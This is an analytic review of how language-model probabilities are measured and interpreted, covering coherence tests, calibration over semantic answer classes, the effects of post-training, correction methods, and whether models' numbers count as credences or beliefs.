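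Passing every test may still mean very little. Suppose that exactly one of three labels applies to each item. A model that always gives 1/3 to "the label is X" and 2/3 to "the label is not X" is coherent, although its numbers contain no information about any particular item. Andrews and Sarkar make the same point with a dogmatist who is certain that every stock will rise by exactly 150%.

Good calibration doesn't guarantee coherence either. Suppose a model answers 40% of questions correctly and assigns a confidence of 0.40 to any answer to any question. It is perfectly calibrated on its own answers, but if it considers four directors for *Fight Club*, its confidences add up to 1.60. Its calibration also depends on the mix of questions. If the model is right about 70% of film questions and 10% of chemistry questions, 0.40 is far too low for films and far too high for chemistry.

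Matta and colleagues correctly argue from this example that calibration is an insufficient standard. Their results contradict their other claim, that calibration error rewards numbers stuck near 1. The two measures with that problem had calibration errors of 0.778 and 0.700, compared with 0.251 for grouped sampling, where 0 is perfect. Numbers near 1 are well calibrated only on questions that a model almost always gets right.

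### A problem with the entailment test

Some of the 31.0% may not be incoherence, because the test replaces the model's own view of the first step with the correct answer. This matters if the model was wrong about that step.

Suppose a model wrongly believes that Quentin Tarantino directed *Fight Club*, and is sure that Tarantino was born in 1963. Asked when the director of *Fight Club* was born, it answers "1963" with a confidence of 0.90. Asked when David Fincher was born, it answers "1962" with a confidence of 0.60. The test records a violation because 0.90 is greater than 0.60. But the model is just surer of Tarantino's birth year than of Fincher's, and the law doesn't apply because "The director of *Fight Club* was born in 1963" doesn't entail "Fincher was born in 1962".

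Matta and colleagues say the entailment holds because of how the dataset was built. That is true of the *correct* answers, since anyone who works out the right year by way of Fincher must know when Fincher was born. But the law of probability applies to the answers the model actually gave.

Their product-rule test has the same weakness. It multiplies the model's confidence in the correct first answer by its confidence in the second step, then compares the product with the model's confidence in the answer to the full question. Suppose a model is asked in which country the director of *Fight Club* was born, and it is split evenly between Fincher and Tarantino as the director. Both were born in the United States, so the model can coherently give that answer 0.98. Under the test, that answer should get only 0.50 × 0.98 = 0.49, because the test leaves out the chance of reaching the right country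 through the wrong director.

Chance also produces violations. Suppose a model would give its most common answer 70% of the time, both to the whole question and to the second step. With 16 replies to each, that answer's share will be higher for the whole question about 42% of the time by chance. Even if the true shares were 70% for the whole question and 80% for the second step, this would happen about one time in five. Matta and colleagues respond to the worry about noise by showing that sensitivity to paraphrasing didn't fall when they used more samples, but that check didn't test entailment.

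A fairer test would keep only the questions where the model reliably gets the first step right, take more samples, and count only differences too large to be due to chance. Many violations might remain, but they would be harder to attribute to first-step mistakes or chance.

### Incoherent beliefs or a bad measurement?

Even when the numbers clearly violate the laws of probability, the model's beliefs may be incoherent, or the numbers may misrepresent coherent beliefs. Matta and colleagues accept this, and note that grouped sampling measures a model's credence only if how often it gives each answer matches its credence in that answer. Wagner and Abend's ideal answerer would break that assumption because it always gives its best guess.

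They propose using paraphrases to tell the two explanations apart. If a measure stays the same when a question is reworded but still violates the laws of probability, they would attribute the violations to the model's beliefs. The grouped-sampling measure changed by 0.163 under paraphrasing, so its violations don't show incoherent beliefs by that standard, but the paper still calls them failures of the model.

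A measure could also pass the paraphrase test and still be unfaithful, if it distorted every wording in the same way. Zhu and Griffiths describe a distortion of this kind, borrowed from a theory of human judgment called the Bayesian Sampler. The theory supposes that people have coherent underlying probabilities, draw a few mental samples from them, and combine the result with a prior expectation. If the prior is centred on 0.5, the average report is

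$$\text{report} = \frac{N}{N + 2\beta}\,\theta + \frac{\beta}{N + 2\beta}$$

Here θ is the underlying probability, *N* is the number of samples and β is the strength of the prior. With *N* = 8 and β = 1, the reported probability is 0.8θ + 0.1, which pulls probabilities towards 0.5.

Suppose the underlying probabilities are 0.5 for rain, 0.2 for cold without rain, and therefore 0.7 for rain or cold. The reports are 0.50, 0.26 and 0.66. The first two add up to 0.76 rather than 0.66, so the reports are incoherent even though the underlying probabilities are coherent. The negation test doesn't detect this distortion, because the reports for a claim and its negation still sum to 1. Zhu and Griffiths suggest that training on next-token prediction could produce something similar in language models. Their results fit that idea, but don't establish that the models have coherent underlying probabilities.

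*Beyond Calibration* (Li, He and Li, 2026) provides more direct evidence that the choice of measure matters. The researchers tested Jev, a "typed-decision" model that returns a probability instead of text, and the language model Qwen3.8-27B. Each of 160 items had three possible labels, and they asked separately whether each label applied and whether it didn't.

| Measure | Average distance from a total of 1 | Average total |
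|---|---|---|
| Jev's probabilities | 0.064 | 1.05 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, "yes" and "no" token probabilities | 0.293 | 0.74 |
| Qwen3.8-27B, stated probabilities | 0.122 | 1.05 |

Qwen gave "no" a higher token probability than "yes" for both the claim and its negation in 196 of 480 pairs, while its stated probabilities tended towards "yes". If the model has one set of credences about these labels, at least one of the two measures must distort them.

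Jev came closest on negation, but its probabilities for the three labels added up to 1.14 on average. Wording may account for part of its negation error. "Not X" and "Y or Z" mean the same thing when there are only three labels, yet Jev's answers to the two differed by 0.060 on average, nearly as much as the negation error of 0.064 in the table.

Incoherence also wouldn't prove that a model has no beliefs. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that a decision-maker can truthfully report the beliefs that guide its choices even if those beliefs don't form a consistent probability distribution.

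### Which models should be coherent?

Hofweber and colleagues argue that if a model's credences are incoherent, whether that is a fault depends on how developers trained the model. They distinguish being irrational from being *arational*. A person with contradictory beliefs is irrational because norms of rationality apply to people and this person fails to meet them, while a toaster is arational because the norms don't apply to it.

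On their account, base models are generally arational. The models' task is to match training text that contradicts itself, so demanding coherence could conflict with the task. Good predictions can also break the entailment law if read as credences, because people more often call a golden retriever a dog than a mammal. This may partly explain why larger base models satisfied certain logical constraints less often than smaller ones in a study by Richardson and colleagues.

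People, unlike base models, try to represent the world, which contains no contradictions. Hofweber and colleagues argue that training for truthfulness can give a model the same aim, and that the norms of coherence then apply to it. They apply to outright beliefs because contradictory beliefs can't all be true. For credences, Hofweber and colleagues rely on an *accuracy argument* that the philosopher James Joyce published in 1998.

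The argument starts from the idea that a credence should be close to 1 if the claim is true and close to 0 if it is false. The Brier score measures the total error for a set of claims:

$$\text{Brier score} = \sum_{i} (t_i - c_i)^2$$

Here $c_i$ is the credence in claim *i*, and $t_i$ is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. A lower score is better. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.80 that Fincher directed *Fight Club* and 0.40 that he didn't. Lowering both by 0.10 makes them coherent and improves the score whatever the truth is:

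| Credences | Score if he directed it | Score if he didn't |
|---|---|---|
| 0.80 and 0.40 | 0.20 | 1.00 |
| 0.70 and 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.98 |

Joyce proved that for any incoherent set of credences, some coherent set is more accurate however the world turns out. Anyone who aims at accuracy therefore has a reason to avoid incoherence, even without knowing which claims are true.

The argument depends on how error is measured. If the penalty were the plain distance from the truth instead of its square, both rows of the table would score 0.60 and 1.40, and becoming coherent would not reduce the error. The argument also requires that the model aim at truth. Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that human feedback may reward what the raters *believe* to be true rather than what is true.

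Users have a reason to want coherent probabilities whatever the model's aims, and whether or not any norm applies to it. A company that sets betting prices from a base model's incoherent probabilities can lose money to Andrews and Sarkar's gambler.

Hofweber and colleagues argue that a failed test is also hard to interpret when a model was trained first on contradictory text and then for truthfulness. The model may be failing to meet the norm of coherence, or it may have learned its original text well. To tell which, researchers would have to control how contradictory the training text is. Hofweber and colleagues report that Hase and colleagues did this in 2024 by training a new model on partly synthetic text, and that its probabilities seemed to track the amount of contradiction. Hofweber's group thinks this largely supports the view that rational norms affect models, but a model that only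 imitated its training text would show the same pattern.

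## Checking the numbers against the truth

Coherent credences can still be badly wrong, so an evaluator also has to compare a model's probabilities with the facts. Such a test of calibration needs many questions. If a model gives "David Fincher" a probability of 0.70, the answer is right, but that doesn't show whether 0.70 was the right number. (This figure is illustrative, as are any below that don't come from a named study.)

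### Testing calibration over meanings

Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, using the total probability of all replies with the same meaning. Their *collapsing function* takes a question and a reply and returns the reply's meaning class. For most maths answers, a simple program extracts the final number or expression. For factual questions answered in full sentences, a language model reduces each reply to a short answer and judges which short answers match.

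For each question, the researchers sampled 50 replies at a temperature of 1, using a prompt with five worked examples. The share of replies in the largest class is the model's *semantic confidence*. If 35 of the 50 replies name Fincher, the semantic confidence is 0.70. The model is counted as right on this question because Fincher, its most common answer, is correct.

They used two sets of maths problems, GSM8K (school level) and OpenMathInstruct-2 (mostly competition level), and two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and SimpleQA. They tested base and post-trained models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from families such as Qwen, Gemma, Llama and Mistral. The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence or, for maths only, after writing out their reasoning. In total, they ran more than 650 evaluations.

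Choosing the largest class and measuring its share in the same replies exaggerates confidence a little. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) analyse this bias in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*. Suppose a model is evenly split between Fincher and Tarantino. One name will usually lead by chance, and the leader's share averages 0.62 in ten replies and 0.56 in 50. To avoid the bias, they choose the answer using some of the replies and measure its share in the others, which gives 0.50 on average in this example. In tests on five commercial models and three sets of open questions, this method had a lower calibration error than the models' stated confidence in most cases. The bias makes models look overconfident, so it can't explain why some of the models in Nakkiran and colleagues' study did so well.

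### Which models were calibrated?

Base models that answered directly were well calibrated in nearly every evaluation, whether they replied with a phrase or a full sentence. Size made little difference, even for models with a billion parameters or fewer. A small model gets fewer questions right, but its confidence is lower to match.

Many post-trained models were miscalibrated, usually because they were overconfident. Writing out the reasoning also worsened calibration on the maths problems, even for base models, which became *under*confident.

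Underconfidence arises when a model often makes mistakes but rarely makes the same one twice. Suppose it reaches the right answer in 30 of 50 attempts and makes a different mistake in each of the other 20. Its most common answer is right, but its semantic confidence is only 0.60. If this happens on nearly every problem, its accuracy will be close to 100% and its confidence only 60%. Post-trained models that reasoned first were also underconfident on GSM8K, but they were overconfident on the harder maths problems. Averaging over a reasoning model's attempts can therefore give a confidence that is either too high or too low.

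### Why would a text predictor be calibrated?

Nobody trained the base models to be calibrated over meanings. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the models' calibration to the *loss* that pretraining minimises, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the text that came next.

Take a group of questions on which a model gives its favourite answer a probability of 0.70 but is right only 60% of the time. If the model changed that 0.70 to some other value *c*, and kept the relative probabilities of the wordings within each answer the same, the part of its average loss that depends on *c* would be

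$$L(c) = -0.6 \ln c - 0.4 \ln(1 - c)$$

The model's average loss is 0.696 when its confidence *c* is 0.70 and reaches its minimum of 0.673 at *c* = 0.60. The model could therefore predict text better just by lowering its confidence to 0.60 whenever it is 0.70. It has been proved in general that a model is perfectly calibrated in this sense if and only if no adjustment of this kind would reduce its loss.

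The next step is to assume that pretraining finds any improvement that is easy for the network to learn. This is plausible because it doesn't require the model to be the best possible predictor. Mathematicians have proved related results for simpler networks, but they haven't proved this assumption.

The adjustment also has to be easy to learn, which is less obvious, because a language model can only change its answer's probability one token at a time. To lower the probability of the Fincher class from 0.70 to 0.60, the model has to multiply the probability of every string in that class by 0.60/0.70, or 0.857, and that of every other string by 0.40/0.30, or 1.333. If "David" as a first token leads to Fincher 98% of the time, its probability should be multiplied by

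$$0.98 \times 0.857 + 0.02 \times 1.333 \approx 0.87$$

If "The", as in "The director was", leads to Fincher 70% of the time, the same calculation gives 1, so the probability of "The" stays the same and the model makes the adjustment at a later token. To do this, the model has to estimate at each point how likely it is to end up at its favourite answer. The researchers prove that a model with those estimates would need only a little extra computation to make the adjustment.

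This explains the difference between direct answers and written reasoning. A model can plausibly predict which director it will name before it chooses a wording, but it usually can't predict the answer to a long maths problem before working through it, which is why writing out the reasoning helps.

The researchers tested this explanation with an *adapter*, a small set of extra weights attached to a model. They trained it to predict the distribution of the original model's final answers from the question alone, without using the correct answers. They did this for five Qwen2.5 base models and all three answer styles on GSM8K, for a total of 15 cases. The model was well calibrated in the cases where the adapter closely matched its answers. When models wrote out their reasoning, and when the smallest model answered in sentences, both the match and the calibration were poor.

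It is impressive that a measurement made without an answer key could predict calibration. But most of the evidence comes from comparing reasoning with direct answers, so some other effect of reasoning could have produced the same pattern.

The argument also applies only to the answer the model gives the highest probability. Calibrating the probabilities of all the answers at once would take far more kinds of adjustment than a model could easily learn. So even if a base model's 0.70 for Fincher is reliable, its 0.15 for Tarantino might not be.

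Pretraining rewards predicting the text that came next, whether or not it is true. Written answers to most trivia questions are usually correct, so the difference hardly matters there. Nakkiran and colleagues expect different behaviour on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, but they didn't test it. If most texts that answer a question repeat the same myth, a good text predictor should give the myth a high probability.

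### What post-training changes

The argument still applies to fine-tuning on examples of good responses, which uses the same kind of loss as pretraining, but not to training on rewards or preferences. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three models: the base model Mistral 7B, a version fine-tuned on example responses, and a version of that one trained further with direct preference optimisation, which makes preferred responses more probable relative to rejected ones. The third model was significantly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. This is only one family of models, but the comparison suggests that the preference training caused the miscalibration.

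*Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026) also blames the reward, arguing that overconfidence is a structural consequence of rewarding whole responses for being correct. Benchmarks can add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) cites Kalai and colleagues' point that most benchmarks score "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer, so a model loses nothing by guessing. It also cites Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues' finding that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer presented as their own than in the same answer from a user.

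A reward for correct answers also treats all wrong replies alike. A model that gives the same wrong answer eight times gets the same reward as one that gives eight different wrong answers, although repeating an answer suggests more confidence in it. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second reward based on agreement between replies. A correct reply gets more of it if the other replies agree, and a wrong reply gets more if they don't. Out of eight replies, a wrong one that matches five of the other seven gets 2/7 of the maximum, and a wrong one that matches none gets all of it.

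This training reduced average calibration error on four sets of questions by 35% to 57% compared with the original models. Training the same models on correctness alone made little difference. The average error rose from 0.173 to 0.186 for Llama and changed even less for Qwen and Mistral. This suggests that a correctness reward doesn't always damage calibration much. It doesn't contradict the larger effects found elsewhere, because these were short runs on 10,000 questions, and Yu and colleagues calculated confidence from semantic entropy instead of the largest class's share.

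### Were the numbers supposed to match?

Wagner and Abend argue that the probability of an answer was never meant to equal its chance of being right, so calling the difference a calibration failure is a category error. For models trained on rewards, this is largely compatible with Nakkiran and colleagues' findings, since both papers expect such training to concentrate probability on one answer. Nakkiran and colleagues describe the result as broken calibration, while Wagner and Abend see it as what a guesser should do. On either account, an evaluator shouldn't read a credence directly from the model's answers.

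The papers seem to conflict over base models. Wagner and Abend point out that a question can make a text predictor imitate people who are guessing, and people who want to be right always give their best guess. If so, base models should also be overconfident when they answer questions, but those in the study weren't.

Their example of a faithful reporter helps explain this, as it did for the true-or-false prompt. People who write down answers to trivia and maths questions have usually looked them up or worked them out, so their text contains few guesses. Five worked examples with correct answers make the prompt look even more like text written by such people.

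The calibration of base models therefore fits Wagner and Abend's framework, but it doesn't fit two of their claims. They write that text generally doesn't reflect the probabilities of events, apart from some toy settings, which is too pessimistic for four large sets of ordinary questions. They also say that studies using output probabilities generally find poor calibration, but that isn't true of base models that answer directly.

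Their account also doesn't predict the underconfidence on GSM8K. A post-trained model optimized only for correctness should give its best answer every time, yet many of these models gave it too rarely, probably because they couldn't carry out the reasoning reliably. Reasoning errors can therefore lower the share of replies that give an answer, even when the evidence for that answer is overwhelming.

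### Correcting the probabilities

If a model's probabilities are systematically wrong, an evaluator can correct them, as Kadavath and colleagues did by raising the temperature. Dixon's *Calibrating Semantic Uncertainty from Observable Language-Model Probabilities* proposes a more general method called a *semantic map*.

The evaluator first lists the possible states of the world. In Dixon's medical example, a patient's case is urgent or routine, or there is too little information to tell. The evaluator then assigns each phrase to a state, or to a separate group if it fits none. The evaluator has to settle these choices before seeing the test results.

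The evaluator then adds up the probabilities of the phrases in each category. Suppose the totals are 0.60 for urgent, 0.25 for routine and 0.10 for "insufficient information". Their sum, the expressed mass, is 0.95, and dividing each total by it gives 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11. These numbers still describe the model's language. To turn them into estimates about the patient, the evaluator fits a correction on other cases for which the correct probabilities are known. The correction might change the three numbers to 0.51, 0.48 and 0.01.

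With only two states, a correction of the kind Dixon uses has the form

$$\ln \frac{q}{1-q} = a + b \ln \frac{p}{1-p}$$

Here *p* is the model's normalised probability, *q* is the corrected one, and the evaluator chooses *a* and *b* to fit the known cases. A value of *b* below 1 reduces overconfidence, and *a* corrects a constant bias towards one answer. Raising the temperature to 2.5 has the same effect on two options as setting *a* = 0 and *b* = 0.4. With three states, the correction applies to the ratios between their probabilities.

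Errors can enter before the correction. The evaluator may assign phrases to the wrong state, or miscalculate their probabilities. Let *e* be the total of both errors, and let *m* be a lower limit on the true expressed mass. As long as *e* is less than *m*, Dixon proves that the errors in the normalised probabilities, added up over all the states, are at most

$$\frac{2e}{m}$$

In Dixon's example, misassigned phrases contribute 0.02 and miscalculation 0.01, so *e* is 0.03. The limit is 0.075 with an expressed mass of 0.80, but rises to 0.30 with an expressed mass of 0.20, because the same errors make up a larger share of the probability that remains. The correction can magnify these errors further if very different cases produce almost the same replies, because it then has to stretch small differences in the model's probabilities and stretches the errors as well.

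### How well did the correction work?

Dixon tested the method on the two models from the presentation experiment, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.0-mini. Each model received 520 artificial scenarios of the same kind, with three possible states and exactly known probabilities. For each model, Dixon used 240 scenarios to fit the correction and held out 100 others for the final test.

On those 100, the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between the corrected and the exact probabilities was 0.039 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.037 for GPT-4.0-mini. For a question with two answers, a divergence of that size is roughly the difference between probabilities of 0.50 and 0.75, so the estimates were informative but not precise. The method also gave each estimate a margin of error meant to cover 90% of new cases, and the margins covered 94% and 90% respectively. Asking the same question again would have helped very little,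 because less than 2% of the squared error came from variation between repeats and the rest stayed the same each time.

Dixon measured uncertainty by entropy. Before the correction, the entropy of the model's probabilities had a correlation of about −0.001 with the entropy of the exact ones, so it gave almost no indication of how uncertain the case really was. After the correction, the correlation was 0.742.

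A bias towards one answer can cause this. Suppose a model's bias multiplies the odds of "yes" by 9. When the evidence is evenly balanced, the model gives "yes" 0.90 and looks confident. When the correct probability is only 0.10, the model gives "yes" 0.50 and looks undecided. The probabilities contain useful information in both cases, but their spread is misleading until the evaluator removes the bias.

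A separate experiment compared phrase probabilities with the probabilities that the same model stated in its reply. The model read 200 short market commentaries and classified the outlook for US shares in each as "risk-on", "risk-off", "mixed" or "unsure". The most probable label matched the reference label for 177 commentaries (88.5%) using phrase probabilities and 163 (81.5%) using stated probabilities. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 13 percentage points.

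This counts against any general rule that stated probabilities are better. But the reference labels were hand-checked interpretations of the commentaries and didn't depend on what the market did next, so the comparison shows which method agreed better with a careful reader rather than which better predicted events.

The evidence for the method is also narrow. Both models are small and old, the main experiment used artificial scenarios, and the other texts were all about finance. In the main experiment, the models could answer only with three fixed codes, which together received more than 99.9999% of the probability. The experiment therefore did not test the hard parts of the method, which are sorting free text and handling low expressed mass.

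Kim and Kang warn that a calibration fitted under one prompt may not hold under another. Dixon found that just moving the evidence could shift the estimates.

No one can look up the correct probability that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, given what a model has read. For ordinary questions like this, an evaluator would have to correct the model's probabilities using a record of its right and wrong answers. The corrected number would then estimate how often the model is right on similar questions, and it would depend on which questions the evaluator considers similar.

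### A good forecast may not be a belief

Suppose a friend says they are 98% sure that Fincher directed *Fight Club*. You have kept a record of their claims about films, and when they say 98%, they are right 83% of the time. If you have no other information, your credence should be about 83%, but your friend's is still 98%. Your number combines what they told you with a record they may never have seen.

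One of the two numbers can even be high when the other is low. If another friend is wrong 95% of the time when they firmly deny that someone directed a film, their firm denial that Fincher directed one is good evidence that he did. You can make an accurate forecast from their denial, but it would be absurd to report that forecast as their belief.

A corrected probability from a language model likewise depends on the record the evaluator supplies. A raw probability of 0.98 might become 0.83 after a correction fitted to film questions, and 0.60 after one fitted to a mixture of films and chemistry. The model and its reply are the same in both cases, so if the corrected number were the model's belief, the evaluator could change that belief by choosing other test questions. Good calibration doesn't show that the number is a belief either, since a constant guess can also be calibrated. Dixon accepts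 this point, saying that the method estimates the probabilities of states from observable language without giving access to a model's "true belief".

The calibration of base models is better evidence of something inside the model, because nobody corrects their probabilities afterwards. If Nakkiran and colleagues are right, the network itself learned to adjust its confidence during training. But it learned to match text, so on a question where most writers repeat a myth, the same process would make the model confident and wrong. That confidence would be a poor forecast, even if it turned out to be what the model believed.

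## When the number counts as a credence

Suppose that every step so far has succeeded. An evaluator has counted all the ways of saying that Fincher directed *Fight Club*, dealt with hedges and refusals, pooled several neutral wordings and arrived at 0.80. The number fits the model's numbers for related claims, and on similar questions such numbers match how often the model is right. (The 0.80 is illustrative, as are any figures below that don't come from a named study.)

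For 0.80 to be the model's credence, the model must also have some state that works as a degree of belief about who directed the film, and the number must reflect how strong that belief is.

### Do models have credences at all?

Keeling and Street take a model's credences to be the same kind of mental state as a person's, with the same role in causing behaviour. A computer could have such a state if a credence is defined by that role rather than by the material it is made of. Accepting this view of credences doesn't require believing that models are conscious.

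Keeling and Street give little weight to a model's own reports of confidence, because training teaches models to write as people do, and people often say how sure they are. They think a better argument would start from what models can do. For example, a model can move through a simulated space using commands such as "move left" and then describe the layout. It might do this by having degrees of confidence about where things are, or by using statistical patterns in how people write about space. They conclude that it is plausible that models have credences, but that the evidence as of 2024 was inconclusive.

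They also worry that, even if models have credences, the usual methods might not detect them, in which case most published claims about a model's confidence would be false. They know of no mechanism that would make the share of a model's replies giving an answer match its credence in that answer, and Wagner and Abend's ideal answerer shows how the two can differ.

### Belief and truth

Hofweber and colleagues begin by rejecting the argument that models have beliefs because they seem to know things, such as that Paris is the capital of France, and knowing something involves believing it. They object that people can also learn about the world from a dictionary or from animal tracks in snow, though neither the dictionary nor the snow knows anything.

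On this account, a belief must have truth as its standard of correctness. Imagining that you are the head chef at a French restaurant is not defective just because you aren't, but believing it when it is false is defective, even if the belief makes you more confident in the kitchen.

By this standard, base models probably have no beliefs, because training shapes their internal states only to predict text. A base model might well build an accurate picture of the world because that helps it predict, but a simpler, false picture would be working correctly if it predicted the text better. For example, a state that leads a model to describe bananas as green is working correctly if that is how people write about bananas.

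Training for truthfulness can give the states a new purpose. Hofweber and colleagues think connecting a model to a camera, or training it on text that developers chose because it was true, could do the same. Training on text that merely happens to be true wouldn't be enough, because the standard depends on what the states are for. They admit it is unclear exactly what gives a state this purpose.

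Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, object to the related argument that a model can't know anything because all it does is predict sequences. They argue that a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. For example, evolution selected humans for reproduction, but humans still track the truth in some areas. Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, use the term "redescription fallacy" for inferring from a model's training objective that all the model does is predict tokens.

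Hofweber and colleagues don't commit that fallacy, since they allow that a base model may represent the world, but the comparison with evolution is a problem for them too. If the process that shaped a state determines its purpose, the purpose of human beliefs would seem to be to help people reproduce, with truth only as a means. They could reply that a state can acquire truth as its purpose because it helps by being true, but then a base model's states might acquire that purpose in the same way. So their line between base models and models trained for truthfulness looks less sharp than they suggest.

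If they are right, base models, which gave the best-calibrated answers in Nakkiran and colleagues' tests, are the least likely to have beliefs. Models trained for truthfulness may have beliefs, but training on rewards tends to concentrate probability on one answer, which hides the strength of those beliefs from evaluators.

### Four standards for a belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what would make a state inside a model worth calling a belief. They look for such states in the model's *activations*, the numbers the network computes at each layer as it processes text. A common tool for this is a *probe*, a small separate model that uses some of these numbers to estimate whether a sentence is true, without access to the text. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards, which a representation can meet to varying degrees.

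| Standard | What it requires | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | The readings are mostly right where the model should know the answer | "Fincher directed *Fight Club*" gets a high reading |
| Coherence | The readings roughly obey logic and probability, cover combined claims and survive rewording | "Fincher didn't direct *Fight Club*" gets a low reading |
| Uniformity | The same method works across subjects | A method that works for films also works for chemistry |
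| Use | The model relies on the representation when it decides what to write | Changing the representation changes which films the model recommends to a Fincher fan |

Accuracy is on the list because beliefs are supposed to help explain why models do so well, and mostly false beliefs wouldn't. But accuracy isn't enough, because researchers can test it only on settled questions, whose true answers also tend to be widely accepted and easy to check online. A probe might detect one of those properties instead of truth. Herrmann and Levinstein had earlier tested Azaria and Mitchell's method, which trains probes on sentences such as "Paris is the capital of France". The probes' accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% when the test included negated sentences, even after they had trained on other negations.

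Coherence has a similar weakness, since a probe that detected what most Westerners believe could also give fairly coherent readings. The evidence on uniformity is mixed at best. Marks and Tegmark found that the activation pattern that separates true from false sentences can differ even between sentences about cities and their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein see uniformity as a practical requirement. A model that tracked the truth differently for each subject would have beliefs in some sense, but no single method could read them.

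Researchers have to intervene on a model to test whether it uses a representation. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model whether to take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple out into the rain. If researchers alter the activations for "umbrellas help keep people dry" to resemble those for a false sentence, and the model then recommends the newspaper, it was probably relying on that representation. Millière and Buckner explain that this step matters because a successful probe shows only that the information is present, not that the model uses it. They cite an experiment in which erasing information about singular and plural made a model worse at matching verbs to subjects.

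The use of beliefs is harder to test than the use of grammar, because what people do with a belief also depends on what they want. For example, an honest speaker and a liar both benefit from accurate beliefs, but they say opposite things.

A token probability can't itself meet the standard of use, because the network produces it at the end of its computation. A probability of 0.80 for "Yes" is at best a sign of an earlier state that the model did use.

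### Why activations still need a bridge principle

Wording still matters when evaluators read a model's activations instead of its answers, because they have to give the model a sentence, and the activations depend on how that sentence is worded. Herrmann and Levinstein note that most of this research has measured attitudes to sentences, and suggest looking for how models represent possibilities themselves. Until researchers can do that, they need rules for deciding which sentences express the same proposition and what to do when the readings for those sentences differ.

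An evaluator also needs a reason to treat a probe's reading as the model's degree of belief. The evaluator trains the probe to separate true sentences from false ones, so a reading of 0.80 may reflect how well the probe separates them rather than how confident the model is. The reading would then be like a forecast you make from a friend's claims and past record, which can differ from the friend's own credence.

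Keeling and Street add that a model's internal state can carry information about truth without being a belief. If a model had desires, and they happened to be stronger for true claims to be true than for false claims to be true, a probe could predict truth from the desires. Even a state that worked like a belief might only sort claims into true and false, without recording a degree of confidence.

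### Inferring credences from choices

On the other reading, a credence summarizes how someone chooses, so the right evidence for it would be a consistent pattern of choices. Keeling and Street point out that researchers who attributed credences to models weren't collecting such evidence. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) did collect it for nine models, including Gemma 3, DeepSeek V3.2 and two versions of GPT-5.6.

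The questions were of three kinds, with 500 of each. One was whether a patient has chronic kidney disease, based on real survey data. Another was whether a player in Werewolf, a game of hidden roles, is a werewolf. The third was which of two conditions in a social science experiment produced the higher average result.

Each model answered 16 separate prompts about every case. In three, it rated how likely the claim was, using a number, a five-point verbal scale or one of five ranges. In the other 13, it made a decision, such as whether to screen the patient. One of these 13 included no rule for deciding, and the other 12 used four probability thresholds, each presented in three ways. For a threshold of 20%, the model might read that it should screen if the probability of disease is at least 20%, that missing a sick patient is four times as bad as screening a healthy one, or that a bet wins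 4 points if the patient is sick and loses 1 if not.

The three versions call for the same decision. If the patient is sick with probability *p*, the bet's expected gain is

$$4p - (1 - p) = 5p - 1$$

which is positive when *p* is above 0.20. In general, a bet that wins *r* points or loses 1 is worth taking when *p* is above 1/(*r* + 1). Smolin and Wilder used wins of 19, 9, 4 and 2 points, which give thresholds of 5%, 10%, 20% and 33.3%. A model that takes the first two bets and refuses the others is acting as if its credence were between 0.10 and 0.20, and the evaluator has learned this without asking for a number.

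Real choices are less tidy, so Smolin and Wilder treat them as noisy signs of a hidden number *z*, between 0 and 1, for each case. For each decision prompt, they fit

$$\ln \frac{P(\text{act})}{1 - P(\text{act})} = a + b \ln \frac{z}{1 - z}$$

with *b* above 0, so a higher *z* always makes the model more likely to act. The value of *z* at which it acts half the time is its effective threshold. They set the scale of *z* by assuming that the model's stated probability equals *z* on average.

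The study tested whether one number, *z*, could connect a model's reports to its decisions. On new cases, it estimated *z* from the three reports of likelihood to predict the 13 decisions, then estimated *z* from the decisions to predict the reports. For the most capable models, the predictions put 80% to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing, and explained 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. The predictions were much worse for less capable models. Adding a second hidden number barely changed the predictions, so there was no sign that a second was needed.

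Some of the weaker models acted as if the three versions were different problems. They often needed a higher *z* to accept a bet than to act on an equivalent threshold. These differences mostly disappeared in the strongest models. Predictions for those models also remained accurate on one presentation and one kind of case that Smolin and Wilder had left out of the fitting.

This is good evidence that some recent models meet a behavioural version of the use standard. It also weakens Herrmann and Levinstein's 2024 doubts about finding stable beliefs from behaviour alone. They worried that bets can't measure the beliefs of a model that can't collect its winnings and might not want them. Smolin and Wilder's test requires only that one number can predict the model's choices, whether or not the model cares about winning.

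But the choices were hypothetical, and the prompts told the models to reason first. A model could write "about 15%" in its reasoning and then apply the rule in the prompt. A simple medical risk calculator with adjustable thresholds could pass the kidney disease test the same way, and few people would say that it has beliefs. *Interpretationists* would be less troubled by this, because they hold that a system has beliefs if treating it as a rational believer predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder don't take a side and accept that a sceptic could grant all their results and still deny that the models believe anything. Researchers would also have to show that a state inside the model causes the choices, on Keeling and Street's reading.

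The study also supports stated probabilities more directly than token probabilities, which it didn't measure. For the best models, a single stated probability gave over 90% of the predictive performance of all the other answers combined. An evaluator could run the same test on a number computed from "Yes" and "No" tokens. For the Fincher question, the bets would need higher thresholds, since credences of 0.70 and 0.90 would lead to the same choices in all four of Smolin and Wilder's bets. A bet that wins 1 point or loses 4 would distinguish the two credences, because it is worth taking only at a credence above 0.80.

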